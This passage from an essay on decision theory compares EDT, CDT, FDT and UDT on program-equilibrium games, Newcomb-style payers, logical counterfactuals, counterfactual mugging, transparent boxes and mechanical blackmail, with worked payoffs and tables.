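Against the computing program, "return 9" gets $9, while a copy of the computing program would get $5. Slepnev considered this a serious defect because he wanted a program to form a "Nash equilibrium in algorithms" with its copy, meaning that neither side could earn more by submitting a different program.

Game theorists study such contests as program equilibrium. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) gives the example of CliqueBot, a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against all other programs. A similar program for the $10 game would name 5 against its copy and 10 against any other program. No other program could get any money against it, so nobody would gain by replacing one of the two copies.

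That security costs the clique program money, because it gets nothing from "return 3", while the computing program gets $7 from it. The equilibrium test also doesn't favour an even split. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* cites a known result that programs that compare source code can sustain any feasible division that gives each player more than a hostile opponent could limit it to. In the $10 game, a hostile opponent can leave a player with nothing by naming 10, so a split of $9 and $1 can be as stable as one of $5 each.

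The commenter who had been defending the computing program agreed that Slepnev's test is compelling for a tournament in which people submit programs to play each other. It is less clear that the test applies to an agent that comes across "return 9" out in the world, like a rock with a 9 painted on it. The usual reason for refusing to settle for $1 is that yielding would give others a motive to leave such rocks lying around. The commenter therefore asked how the rock had got there, and distinguished two cases:

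- Someone worked out how the agent would respond and left the rock because the agent would yield. In this case the agent's way of responding helped to put the rock there, and a good algorithm shouldn't conclude that naming 1 is best.
- Whoever left the rock did not consider the agent at all. The rock would have been there anyway, so an agent that insists on $5 loses a dollar and deters nobody.

The commenter couldn't turn this into a formal argument and had doubts, particularly about the second case. The distinction still seems right, and it affects which policy pays more. Consider an agent that must decide in advance how to respond to demands for $9. If it yields, it gets $1 every time. If it insists on $5, it gets nothing from the rocks that were there anyway. But suppose strategic opponents foresee its refusal and ask for $5 instead, leaving it $5. Insisting then pays more on average if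 more than a fifth of the opponents who would demand $9 from a yielding agent are strategic.

The agent can't tell the cases apart by reading its opponent's code, because the code is "return 9" in both. It has to know who wrote the program and why. The commenter assumed it does, since the agent in this discussion can read the source code of the whole world, not just the rock's.

### A human who demands nine dollars

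Soares and Fallenstein describe the game with a human in place of the second program. Both players write down a whole number from 0 to 10. The AI can simulate the human completely and uses the proof search. The human can't simulate the AI but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. The human therefore reasons that the AI will foresee a 9 and write 1.

The human writes 9. The AI looks for a number that provably earns it $10, then $9, and so on, and finds none until it reaches $1, which it gets by writing 1. So the human leaves with $9. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that the AI's greater power to predict costs it money.

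To exploit the AI, the human only needs to know its policy, which is how it would answer each demand. Any other program with the same policy would be just as easy to exploit. The human should demand no more than 9. If the human wrote 10, the AI would get nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to write 0 and let the human have the money.

*Another attempt to explain UDT* (Slepnev, posting as cousin_it, 2010) lists the game among open problems and calls it "the stupid winner paradox". Two superintelligences would presumably settle on $5 each, yet a human can get $9 out of one of them. In the discussion, Vladimir Nesov denied that this was a paradox. He held that the problem stipulates that the weaker player is a "$9 rock", so it is no surprise that the best response to it is $1.

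Thirteen years later Wei Dai, who first proposed UDT, replied that the weaker player, a human, is unlike a rock because they choose their demand by reasoning about the AI. The human demands 9 because they expect the AI to work out their number, treat it as settled and give the best response. If they knew the AI would refuse 9, they would ask for less.

Wei Dai is right about the facts of the case. The human writes 9 because of how the AI reasons, so the 9 belongs with the rocks that someone left on purpose. But the proof search doesn't detect this, because the AI can prove outright that the human writes 9, and that proof still holds when the AI assumes a different answer of its own. Gary Drescher raised the underlying issue in the same thread when discussing agent simulates predictor, a related problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. He accepted that the predictor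 doesn't depend on the agent's choice in the sense of "depend" that UDT then used, but he questioned whether an agent should use that sense when it decides.

The obvious remedy is for the AI to decide how it will respond to the human's number before it works out the number. Wei Dai calls this being logically updateless, because the AI would have to choose its policy before doing certain calculations, not only before making observations. He adds that nobody knows how to build such an agent without running into other problems. In a comment on *I feel like MIRI perhaps mispositioned FDT (their variant of UDT)*, a researcher reports working on a formal version with a colleague for some months and running into several such problems, including commitment races, in which each side tries to bind itself before the other does.

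### Deciding on the spot and committing in advance

A fixed number can be an advantage if the other side sees it before it chooses. Yudkowsky discusses a game from the philosopher Edward McClennen that shows what this requires. Row moves first and either trusts Column or plays safe. Column then chooses whether to exploit Row. If Row trusts Column and isn't exploited, Row gets 4 and Column gets 3. But Column always gets more by exploiting Row, so Row plays safe and each gets 2.

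Column would gain by binding itself not to exploit Row, even if doing so reduced its payoff from 3 to 2.8, since 2.8 is still better than 2. But Row has to know about the commitment. If Column made it privately, Row would still play safe and Column would get 1, its worst result. In the $10 game, the programs read each other's code, so each can freely see the other's commitments.

An AI could therefore defend itself against the human by running "return 5". A human who knew this could do no better than write 5. But the program would get nothing against a rock with 9 written on it, and it would leave $2 unclaimed against "return 3". If the human had already committed to 9, both would get nothing.

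Yudkowsky uses two agents to compare committing in advance with calculating on the spot. One is Gloria, from the earlier example of the table with the $1,000. The other, Reena, follows CDT but can make resolutions it is certain to keep. Like any CDT agent that can bind itself, Reena commits to taking one box if it hears about Newcomb's problem before being examined by the predictor.

Reena needs a warning to commit to a choice in advance, and it needs to know what problem is coming. If it knows only that the problem will be decision-determined, it can't tell which choice to commit to, but it can resolve to do whatever Gloria would do. If such problems might arrive without warning, Reena can extend the resolution to every decision-determined problem it ever meets. The two already agree on action-determined problems, so this broader resolution turns Reena into Gloria.

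A variant of the payment case shows how much the wider resolution is worth. Suppose the payer flips a coin to choose between two rules. It pays $1,000,000 under the first rule if the agent would leave the $1,000, and under the second if the agent would take it. The payer predicts what the agent would do under the selected rule, pays accordingly, and only then tells the agent which rule applies.

Gloria leaves the $1,000 under the first rule and takes it under the second, for an average of $1,000,500. If Reena had resolved always to leave the money, it would get $1,000,000 under the first rule and nothing under the second, an average of $500,000. Without any resolution, it would take the money each time and average slightly more, $501,000. Reena could have matched Gloria with a separate resolution for each rule only if it had known both rules beforehand. By resolving to do what Gloria would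 do, it gets the same result without knowing either.

A resolution also comes too late for some forecasts. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a CDT agent that rewrites itself will still do badly in problems that began before the rewrite. Someone who had copied Reena's original code could base a forecast on the copy, and Reena would believe it had no control over what the copy does. Gloria has reasoned this way from the start, so it has no earlier version that could cause this problem.

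Gloria's method covers only decision-determined problems, so it doesn't solve every version of the $10 game. Against "return 9", Gloria names 1, as the proof-searching agent does. Playing against the human is harder, because the human's demand depends on how Gloria would respond to a 9, even if the human writes 5 and Gloria never faces a 9.

### Running the program again

The computing program outputs 5 against its copy and 1 against "return 9", which anyone can check by running it on both inputs. It outputs 5 every time it runs against its copy. We can therefore run the program to check the claim that its demand would have been $1 against a different opponent, but not the claim that its demand might have been $6 against this one.

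The program does consider 6 during its search, and it proves that if it returns 6, it gets nothing. But it doesn't return 6, so this is another statement with a false premise. A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* described an agent that proves it gets 5 for returning 1 and 1,000 for returning 2. Slepnev's argument establishes that this agent will return 2 and get 1,000, but not that it would have got 5 by returning 1. The commenter thought that second claim had no clear meaning beyond the fact that the search had found a certain theorem.

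Slepnev put words such as "chooses" and "possible" in scare quotes. He claimed to have found a workable concept of "could", on which the things an agent could do are roughly those whose consequences it works out before acting. Another commenter suggested a definition closer to the everyday idea, that an agent could do something if nothing but its own rationality stops it. In this sense the program could have named 6, because it would have done so if 6 had been the best answer. It does name 6 when there is $12 to divide, but a $12 game is a different input.

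Soares and Fallenstein raise the same difficulty with a program that always returns the word "Low". They ask what it would mean for this program to choose "High", and whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent. The computing program is easier to think of as an agent, because its answer depends on its opponent. But once the opponent is fixed, it can return only one number, and we can't infer from its answers to other opponents what would have followed if it had answered this one differently.

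## What changes when an agent imagines choosing otherwise

To compare leaving the $1,000 with taking it, an agent has to imagine the option it won't choose and decide what else to change along with the choice. An agent that is going to take the money can imagine leaving it while the payer's forecast stays the same, or imagine the forecast changing too. EDT, CDT and FDT have different rules for what changes, which is why they disagree under rule B, where the payer pays in advance if it expects the agent to leave the money.

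### Three formulas for the expected payment

Yudkowsky and Soares write all three theories as versions of one calculation, and Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, give the formulas in a shared notation. For each act a, the agent goes through the possible states s of the world, here "paid" and "not paid". It multiplies the total it would get in each state, u(a, s), by a probability for that state, and adds up the results:

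```
EDT:  value(a) = sum over s of  P(s | a) × u(a, s)
CDT:  value(a) = sum over s of  P(s | do(act = a)) × u(a, s)
FDT:  value(a) = sum over s of  P(s | do(output = a)) × u(a, s)
```

The lines differ only in the probability. P(s | a) is the probability the agent would assign to s if it learned that it had done a. In the FDT line, "output" means what the agent's decision procedure returns, given the agent's beliefs and situation.

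The computer scientist Judea Pearl's do operator works on a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. To apply do(X = x), we set X to x and ignore whatever normally determines X. We then recalculate the probability of everything we can reach by following the arrows out of X, and leave the other probabilities unchanged.

Salamon (2009), in *Decision theory*, uses the example of a beach to explain this. The season affects whether it is sunny, and the sunshine and the day of the week affect how many people come. To work out whether more people would have come last Wednesday if it had been sunny, we set the weather to sunny, leave the season and the day unchanged, and recalculate the crowd. If we had instead learned that Wednesday was sunny, we would also have thought it more likely that it was summer.

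Yudkowsky and Soares show why the difference matters for decisions. If a rational agent picks up a $1 bill instead of a $100 bill, it probably has a good reason, such as a nearby stranger buying $1 bills for $1,000. Learning that the agent took the $1 could therefore be good news. But an agent with no such reason would be $99 poorer if it took the $1.

Now suppose that the payer is right 99% of the time, both about agents that leave the $1,000 and about agents that take it. An EDT agent calculates:

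- Leaving: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Taking: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An FDT agent gets the same two figures, provided that the forecast depends on the output of its decision procedure. When it imagines a different output, both its act and the forecast change. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the EDT agent's first figure. This is a slip, since 99% of a million is $990,000, the figure they give for the FDT agent.)

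When a CDT agent imagines choosing otherwise, it changes only its act. If p is its probability that the payer has already paid, leaving is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking is better by $1,000 whatever p is. A CDT agent that understands its situation knows the payer has probably foreseen that it will take the $1,000, so it sets p to 0.01. It values taking at $11,000 and leaving at $10,000. It is right that it will get $11,000 on average, and it disagrees with the FDT agent only about what it would have got by leaving.

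Causal decision theorists say that taking dominates leaving, because taking is better whether or not the payer has paid. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this comparison already holds the forecast fixed, so it restates CDT and gives it no independent support. They are right, but the FDT agent's $990,000 is no more neutral, because it depends on the assumption that the forecast should change in the imagined world.

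The threshold from Newcomb's problem applies here. R × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000 when the payer's accuracy, R, is above 50.05%. The threshold is low because $1,000 is small compared with $1,000,000. If the $1,000 were $100,000, the threshold would be 55%.

This assumes that the payer is equally accurate about both kinds of agent. If it isn't, leavers average more than takers only when they are more than 0.1 percentage points likelier to get the million. A payer that gives the million to 95% of leavers and 94% of takers hardly tells them apart, but leavers still average $950,000 and takers $941,000. An EDT agent cares only about the difference in probability, while an FDT agent also has to know what produces it.

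### Where the agent makes the change

Salamon uses Pearl's diagrams to compare three places where an agent could intervene. It could change its act, as a CDT agent does. It could change its innards, meaning the physical circuitry between its inputs and its acts. Or it could change the output of the abstract algorithm it runs, as an FDT agent does. The table shows how the payer's method of forecasting affects whether the forecast changes in the imagined world.

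| What the agent imagines changing | Payer scanned this agent | Payer studied a separate copy | Payer went by eye colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its act | forecast stays | forecast stays | forecast stays |
| Its innards | forecast changes | forecast stays | forecast stays |
| Its algorithm's output | forecast changes | forecast changes | forecast stays |

The last two methods give different answers in the middle column, where the payer studied another machine running the same code. Nothing inside this agent physically affected the forecast, so an agent that imagines changing only its own internal workings takes the $1,000. An agent that imagines changing its algorithm's output leaves the money, because the other machine runs the same algorithm.

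Intervening on innards also fails under rule C, where only alphabetisers get the million. The agent would find that having an alphabetiser's innards earns $1,000,000, so it would leave the $1,000, as an alphabetiser would. But acting like an alphabetiser doesn't make the agent one, so it would get nothing.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar variant of FDT, in which the agent considers other decision functions and copies the best one. They reject it because the payer forecasts what the agent's real function will do. The agent would still have to imagine the forecast changing as if that function had behaved differently, so the variant doesn't avoid the original difficulty.

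They call the relation behind the last row subjunctive dependence, which holds when two things vary together because both depend on the same computation. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Both might also happen to be pink, but replacing one with a green calculator would leave the other pink.

Some readers of Salamon's post disliked the idea of an abstract algorithm underlying physical events. One compared it to phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released. Another argued that we can compare two processes directly, just as we can call two plants similar without supposing that an ideal plant exists. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether computations exist as abstract objects, but either way they need a rule for which things change together.

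### When a correlation is not a dependence

A forecast based on eye colour or nationality can be reliable without depending on the agent's decision procedure. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a predictor that uses eye colour in a population where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. An FDT or EDT agent that knows this, and knows that its eyes are blue, takes both boxes.

Self-knowledge doesn't always bring EDT and FDT into agreement. Soares and Fallenstein devised a case called XOR blackmail, in which an agent hears a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. It also works out whether the agent would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. It sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

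- The house is sound, and the agent would pay.
- The house has termites, and the agent would refuse.

The agent receives the letter, which explains this arrangement. An EDT agent reasons that if it pays, the house must be sound, and if it refuses, the house must have termites. Losing $1,000 is better news than losing $1,000,000, so the agent pays.

Suppose that 1,000 owners live in a town where 10 houses have termites:

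| What all the owners would do | Who gets a letter | Houses with termites | Total paid to the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | the 990 owners of sound houses | 10 | $990,000 |
| Refuse | the 10 owners of infested houses | 10 | $0 |

Among owners who get a letter, the correlation is perfect, since everyone who pays has a sound house and everyone who refuses has termites. But willingness to pay affects only who gets a letter. Owners who would pay lose an extra $990 each on average and have just as many termites. (Levinstein and Soares put the difference at $1,000, because their formula also charges payers whose houses have termites, although no letter would reach them.)

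CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. If the house has termites, the CDT agent thinks it would still have received the letter, which would mean the infallible predictor had made a mistake. The FDT agent thinks the letter would never have come. Both assume that paying would not have changed whether the house had termites, and that is enough to make refusing better.

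Yudkowsky and Soares prefer this case to the smoking lesion, an older objection to EDT in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Defenders of EDT reply that an agent that has noticed its desire learns nothing more about the lesion from smoking. That reply doesn't help EDT in the letter case, because an EDT agent that knows itself perfectly still pays. The agent does better if it can commit before any letter arrives, because it would then commit to refusing.

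CDT can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring a connection that matters. In a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, Death has predicted which of two cities an agent will be in tomorrow and will be waiting there. The agent values its life at $1,000. For $1 it can buy a truly random coin, which Death can't predict, and flip it to pick the city. The coin would raise its chance of surviving from zero to one half. But a CDT agent treats Death's location as fixed. Whatever it believes about that location, it values the better city at $500 or more and the coin at $499, so it doesn't buy the coin.

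Levinstein and Soares doubt that even committed defenders of CDT would turn down the coin. Schwarz answers that most causal decision theorists don't think CDT gets such cases wrong. The coin is still a harder case for them than Newcomb's problem, because they can't say Death is rewarding irrationality. The agent knows it will die without the coin, but still calculates as if it had at least an even chance of surviving without it.

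### A match that arises by luck

The eye-colour predictor is reliable even though its forecast doesn't depend on the agent's choice. The forum post *Lucky Omega Problem* describes the reverse case, in which there is a dependence that nobody arranged. Omega, a powerful being, picks a program at random from all programs up to a certain length. That program plays a prisoner's dilemma against one that a programmer submitted. Omega truthfully tells the submitted program whether the two have the same source code, but always tells the random program that they do. Only the programmer receives a payoff.

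The submitted program is an agent that tries to earn as much as possible for its programmer, and it receives "yes". Yudkowsky and Soares give suitable payoffs in their version of the prisoner's dilemma: two cooperators get $1,000,000 each, two defectors get $1,000 each, and a lone defector gets $1,001,000 while the cooperator gets nothing.

According to the post, an FDT agent should cooperate because its output also determines what the random program does. A CDT agent that isn't sure which of the two programs it is should cooperate too. The random program always receives "yes" and the submitted one hardly ever does, so an agent that receives "yes" is probably the random program, and in that case its cooperation earns the programmer more money.

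A UDT agent should defect, because it asks which program would have been best to submit before the draw. Compare a program that cooperates only when it hears "yes" with a program that always defects. They earn the same against most opponents, so only the draws in which Omega picks one of these two programs matter:

| Submitted program | Omega picks the conditional cooperator | Omega picks the constant defector |
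|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Constant defector | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The constant defector earns $1,000 more in one of these draws and the same in the other. Even under the theories on which the agent should cooperate, the programmer should have submitted the defector.

One commenter replied that the post conflates two problems. If a match is given, the best program cooperates. If the draw is still undecided, the best program defects. The commenter thought that nothing else could settle which problem the agent should solve.

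That seems right, and it also shows that dependence can arise from a chance match. If Omega happens to draw a matching program, the two copies are deterministic and receive the same input, so they can't answer differently. The match is an accident, as it is with the pink calculators, but here it links two computations. Because such a match is so unlikely, the programmer has almost no reason to plan for it.

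### Whether two systems run the same algorithm

FDT assumes there is a fact about which algorithm a physical system runs. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill doubts that there is one. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and vice versa. It might work out the answer and then reverse the sign, or it might run the same algorithm as ours in a country where a minus sign means "positive". MacAskill says the physical processes in the two calculators don't determine which description is correct. If he is right, whether a payer ran the agent's algorithm depends on how we interpret the payer's symbols, and so does FDT's recommendation.

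One reply is to ask whether we can translate one algorithm into the other, rather than whether they are the same. The foreign calculator agrees with ours on every sum if we flip the sign of its answers, whatever its makers meant by the minus sign. The translation can also be partial. At the table, the agent only needs to match its own "leave" and "take" with the payer's two forecasts, even if the two systems differ in every other way.

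In this approach, the agent starts from the CDT answer and looks for translations that would let it do better. It assigns probability h to the payer's model matching its own procedure in this way, and we assume that a matching model is never wrong. If the model doesn't match, the forecast is fixed, and the payer has paid with probability q.

- Leaving: h × $1,000,000 + (1 − h) × q × $1,000,000
- Taking: (1 − h) × q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

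The term with q is the same in both lines, so leaving is better if h is above 0.001.

This calculation also helps answer another of MacAskill's objections. He describes a series of physical processes that runs gradually from something like a gene to something like a predictor. Somewhere in the series, FDT switches from taking to leaving, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much. If h rises gradually along the series, the switch is harmless because the two options are worth the same at that point. The objection still counts against anyone who thinks dependence is all or nothing.

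Too many translations are possible. MacAskill points out that on most accounts of computation, one physical process runs many algorithms at once. Part of the US economy might happen to have the same structure as an agent's decision procedure, and the agent would then have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice.

A defender can restrict the agent to translations that it can find, test and use. Nobody knows how to find one that links a person's choices to the economy. To test a supposed link with a payer, we could change many agents' choices without changing their genes or backgrounds, and see whether the payer's forecasts change too. The forecasts would change if the payer simulated the agents, but not if it read their genes. The restriction is sensible, but it makes the right choice depend on what an agent can discover, so two agents in the same situation could correctly choose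 differently.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog raises a related objection in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). A realistic predictor won't run an exact copy of the agent's algorithm, so an FDT agent has to ask how a different algorithm would behave if the agent's own algorithm returned something it can't return. Bentham's Bulldog thinks no fact could answer this question.

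An agent could instead suppose that its own algorithm leaves the money, and ask what it would expect the predictor to do if it learned this. But then it would also leave the money when the predictor reads genes, since learning that its algorithm leaves the money would make it more confident that it has the right gene. This is EDT's reasoning, which FDT is supposed to avoid. Counting only correlations with other algorithms doesn't help, because the predictor might use a program to read the gene.

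Bentham's Bulldog also describes two people who are psychologically identical until they face each other in a prisoner's dilemma, where one of them defects. If the other defects too, they seem to run the same algorithm, so FDT favours cooperating. If the other cooperates, they seem to run different algorithms, so FDT favours defecting. This paradox arises only if two agents who are alike in every way before the choice can still choose differently, so it can't arise for two deterministic programs with the same code and input. The objection about inexact copies is more serious, because most payers would use such copies.

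### Supposing something impossible

The difficulty that arose with the program for dividing $10 remains even with an exact copy of the agent. If the agent's procedure returns "take", the statement that it returns "leave" is mathematically false. An FDT agent still has to work out what would follow if that statement were true, which is a logical counterfactual. Levinstein and Soares admit that no full theory of such statements exists. Yudkowsky and Soares call finding the structure of subjunctive dependence from observation perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

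They also argue that CDT has a similar problem, because a CDT agent imagines its act changing while its decision function stays the same. Schwarz denies this. He says that when we ask what would happen if someone took one box, we imagine a person whose decision function returns that choice, and such a person is possible.

Schwarz therefore asks why the FDT agent doesn't suppose "I am the kind of agent who leaves the money". This is an ordinary supposition, since such agents could exist. Kocurek develops the same idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. The phrase "my decision algorithm" can name either one fixed function or whichever function the agent would be using in the imagined situation. On the second reading, the supposition is possible because the agent might have used a different function. Kocurek, who favours CDT, thinks this reading is enough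 to give the verdicts FDT's defenders want in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion.

It also suits people better, since few of us know exactly how we decide. Sjölander similarly treats an agent's decision theory as an ordinary variable that could have had a different value. In the smoking lesion problem, he assumes that the lesion doesn't affect which theory the agent follows, and shows this by leaving out the arrow between them.

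But the ordinary supposition seems to change fewer forecasts than the impossible one. If the agent imagines using a different function, a payer that scans the agent will make a different forecast, but a payer that studied a separate copy may not, because the supposition doesn't change the copy's function. The result is then the same as in the innards row of the table above.

It is sometimes an advantage to imagine a change only in oneself, rather than in everyone who follows the same decision theory. In a case that Schwarz calls Procreation, someone is deciding whether to have a child, which would make their life miserable. They have reason to believe that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, they would probably not exist, so FDT tells them to have the child. If they imagined only that they themselves were the kind of person who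 declines, their father's decision would not change.

Another approach is to imagine a programmer choosing the agent's code, and to count only the correlations between forecast and choice that hold whatever code is chosen. A payer that runs the code will forecast whatever the new code does, but a payer that reads a gene won't. This approach doesn't require imagining a mathematical impossibility, but it addresses what code a programmer should write, which may not settle what the agent should choose. The forum post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* describes the two sides as being at an impasse and recasts FDT and its relatives in terms of commitment.

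An artificial agent may not be able to avoid the impossible supposition. If it has read its own source code and is certain which function it runs, it can't treat the function as open. Schwarz has three worries about such an agent:

- As in the proof search, a false premise makes any "if-then" statement true. For a procedure that takes the money, "if it left the money, the payer would pay" is then no truer than its opposite.
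- The agent's probabilities may stop obeying the laws of probability. It would remain certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that basic arithmetic rules out.
- The supposition concerns a general function, not one event. If the agent imagines its procedure leaving $1,000 for this payer, it is unclear whether it should also imagine the procedure leaving $1,000 on a table when there is no payer at all.

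Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may be necessarily true. They add that an FDT agent only has to answer narrow questions, such as how a forecast would change if the agent's output were different. The reply is weaker for an agent that already knows its output, because a mathematician considering an open conjecture doesn't yet know whether it is true.

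Kocurek answers the worry about probability by separating the agent's language from the theorist's. When the agent supposes that its function returns something else, we can describe the agent as interpreting its words differently, so that the sentence is true. The theorist keeps the usual meanings of "and" and "not" and can still apply the laws of probability to the agent's beliefs.

This also suggests that the agent could evaluate a logical counterfactual by checking whether the payer pays under reasonable interpretations that make the supposition true. Kocurek grants that which interpretations are reasonable depends on the context. For the agent at the table, deciding which are reasonable is most of the original problem, because leaving is better under an interpretation that changes the forecast and taking is better under one that keeps it.

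## Payments for choices in situations that never arise

Under rule B, the payer bases the payment on a choice the agent later makes. But a payer that can work out what an agent would do in one situation can do the same for others, including situations the agent will never be in. The payment can then depend on the agent's whole policy. Two agents that have done the same things may get different amounts because one would have acted differently had events gone another way.

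### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, describes an honest payer that tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it works out whether the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails, and gives the agent $10,000 if so and nothing if not. The agent hears about the arrangement only after the coin has landed, and it will never meet the payer again. Written as a program, the case looks like this:

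```
def world(coin):
    would_pay = agent("tails, please pay $100") == "pay"
    if coin == "heads":
        return 10000 if would_pay else 0
    else:
        return -100 if would_pay else 0
```

When the coin lands heads, the world calls the agent with an input that the agent never receives in real life, because nobody asks it for money.

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Paying would still be the better policy if the coin had only a 1% chance of landing heads. The payer also doesn't have to be a good predictor. If it predicts both kinds of agent correctly with probability r, the paying policy is worth r × $5,000 − $50 and the refusing policy is worth (1 − r) × $5,000, so paying is better whenever r is above 50.5%.

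If the coin lands tails, handing over $100 gets the agent nothing, and Nesov concedes that paying then seems absurd. An agent with advance notice could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused. Even a CDT agent would then pay, since losing $100 is better than losing $1,000. Without notice, CDT and EDT agents refuse. UDT agents pay, and so do FDT agents in the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, in which the agent picks a policy rather than a single act. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, a CDT agent would apparently also pay if the payer kept coming back, as in repeated rounds of Newcomb's problem.

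### Choosing a policy instead of an act

A CDT or EDT agent first takes account of what it has seen and then looks for the best act. After tails, it gives heads a probability of zero, so the $10,000 drops out of the calculation. An agent that chooses a policy works in the opposite order. It calculates how well each policy would do on average, judged from before it observed anything, and then does whatever the best policy prescribes for the situation it is in:

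```
value(policy) = sum over situations s of
                P(s, given the policy) × u(s, given the policy)
```

Choosing by earlier probabilities can look like ignoring evidence. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones but found the opposite after tasting both. He thinks that an agent guided by its earlier probabilities would still choose avocado. Abram Demski replies that a policy can prescribe different sandwiches for different tastes. Even by the earlier probabilities, "choose whichever you turn out to like" is better than "always choose avocado".

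What the agent would do if it liked avocado has no effect on what happens if it likes hummus. In cases like this, the best policy consists of the best act for each situation, so an agent that updates first makes the same choices. The two methods disagree only when an act prescribed for one situation affects what happens in another. In counterfactual mugging, the agent's response to tails changes the payoff after heads (u in the formula). An agent's response can also change P, the probability that it ends up in a given situation.

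### Transparent boxes

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. The first holds $1,000. The payer puts $1,000,000 in the second if it forecasts that the agent would leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. The agent may see a full second box or an empty one, so it has four possible policies. With a payer that is right 99% of the time, they are worth:

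| If the second box is full | If the second box is empty | Average |
|---|---|---|
| leaves the $1,000 | takes the $1,000 | $990,010 |
| leaves the $1,000 | leaves the $1,000 | $990,000 |
| takes the $1,000 | takes the $1,000 | $11,000 |
| takes the $1,000 | leaves the $1,000 | $10,010 |

CDT and EDT agents follow the third policy. If they see the million, taking both boxes gets them $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and no uncertainty remains that could favour taking only one. But the payer predicts this, so 99% of them find the second box empty. Those agents miss the million because they would have taken both boxes if they had seen it, even though they never do.

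An FDT agent follows the first policy. Even when it sees the million, it imagines its procedure giving the other answer to "both boxes are full", and in that imagined world the second box is probably empty. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this by pointing out that CDT and EDT agents would commit themselves to leaving the $1,000 if they knew of the choice in advance. They add that an EDT agent would pay a large sum not to see the boxes, which is an odd result for a theory of rational choice. The agent leaves the $1,000 when the second box is opaque and averages $990,000, so it should be willing to give up as much as $979,000 for a blindfold, provided that the payer takes the blindfold into account.

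Yudkowsky and Soares also observe that the case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with arriving in the city corresponding to seeing the full box. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this difference to how the stories are told, since one involves a man dying in the desert and the other involves money in plain view.

### Mechanical blackmail

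A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Starting the program also sends the agent a letter. She can't stop the program herself once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Starting it has a positive expected payoff for her only if she is more than 99.9% sure of being paid, because she would gain $1,000 if the agent pays and lose $1,000,000 if it doesn't.

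CDT and EDT agents pay once they have the letter, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer knows this, so she sends them letters. An FDT agent would refuse to pay, so a blackmailer who never makes mistakes doesn't send it one.

Suppose that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay with probability e. A policy of paying costs $1,000 every time, while a policy of refusing costs $1,000,000 when she makes this mistake and nothing otherwise, for an average of e × $1,000,000. The average costs are equal when e is $1,000 divided by $1,000,000, or 0.1%.

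| Chance that she wrongly threatens a refuser | Average cost of refusing | Average cost of paying | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | $110 | $1,000 | refuse |
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 | refuse |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | equal |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 | pay |

Yudkowsky and Soares correctly conclude that the FDT agent refuses to pay when the chance of error is 0.09%. They then write that it pays when the chance is 0.011%, apparently a slip for 0.11% or some other figure above the threshold, since refusing is much cheaper at 0.011%. If the blackmailer also fails, at the same rate e, to threaten some agents who would pay, the threshold falls only slightly, to 0.0999%.

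At an error rate of 0.09%, 9 out of every 10,000 refusers get a letter and lose $1,000,000 each, for a total of $9,000,000. If all 10,000 paid $1,000 each, they would lose $10,000,000 in total. Refusing therefore saves the group $1,000,000, but nine agents each lose $1,000,000 when they could have paid $1,000 instead.

### Which choices a fair rule may read

In all three cases the payer or blackmailer ignores how the agent decides, so none of them resembles rule C, which pays only alphabetisers. They are fair tests of decision-making only if a fair rule may depend on the counterfactual actions they use, and definitions of fairness differ on that.

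In Yudkowsky's class of decision-determined problems, an agent's payment can depend only on its choices in decisions it actually faces. This excludes counterfactual mugging, because an agent that sees heads never has to decide whether to pay. It also excludes the transparent boxes, at least for agents who miss the million without ever seeing it, and mechanical blackmail, at least for agents who never get a blackmail letter. On a strict reading, it even excludes the hitchhiking case, since a traveller left in the desert never gets to decide whether to pay. This is awkward for Yudkowsky, who uses that case to defend payments for dispositions.

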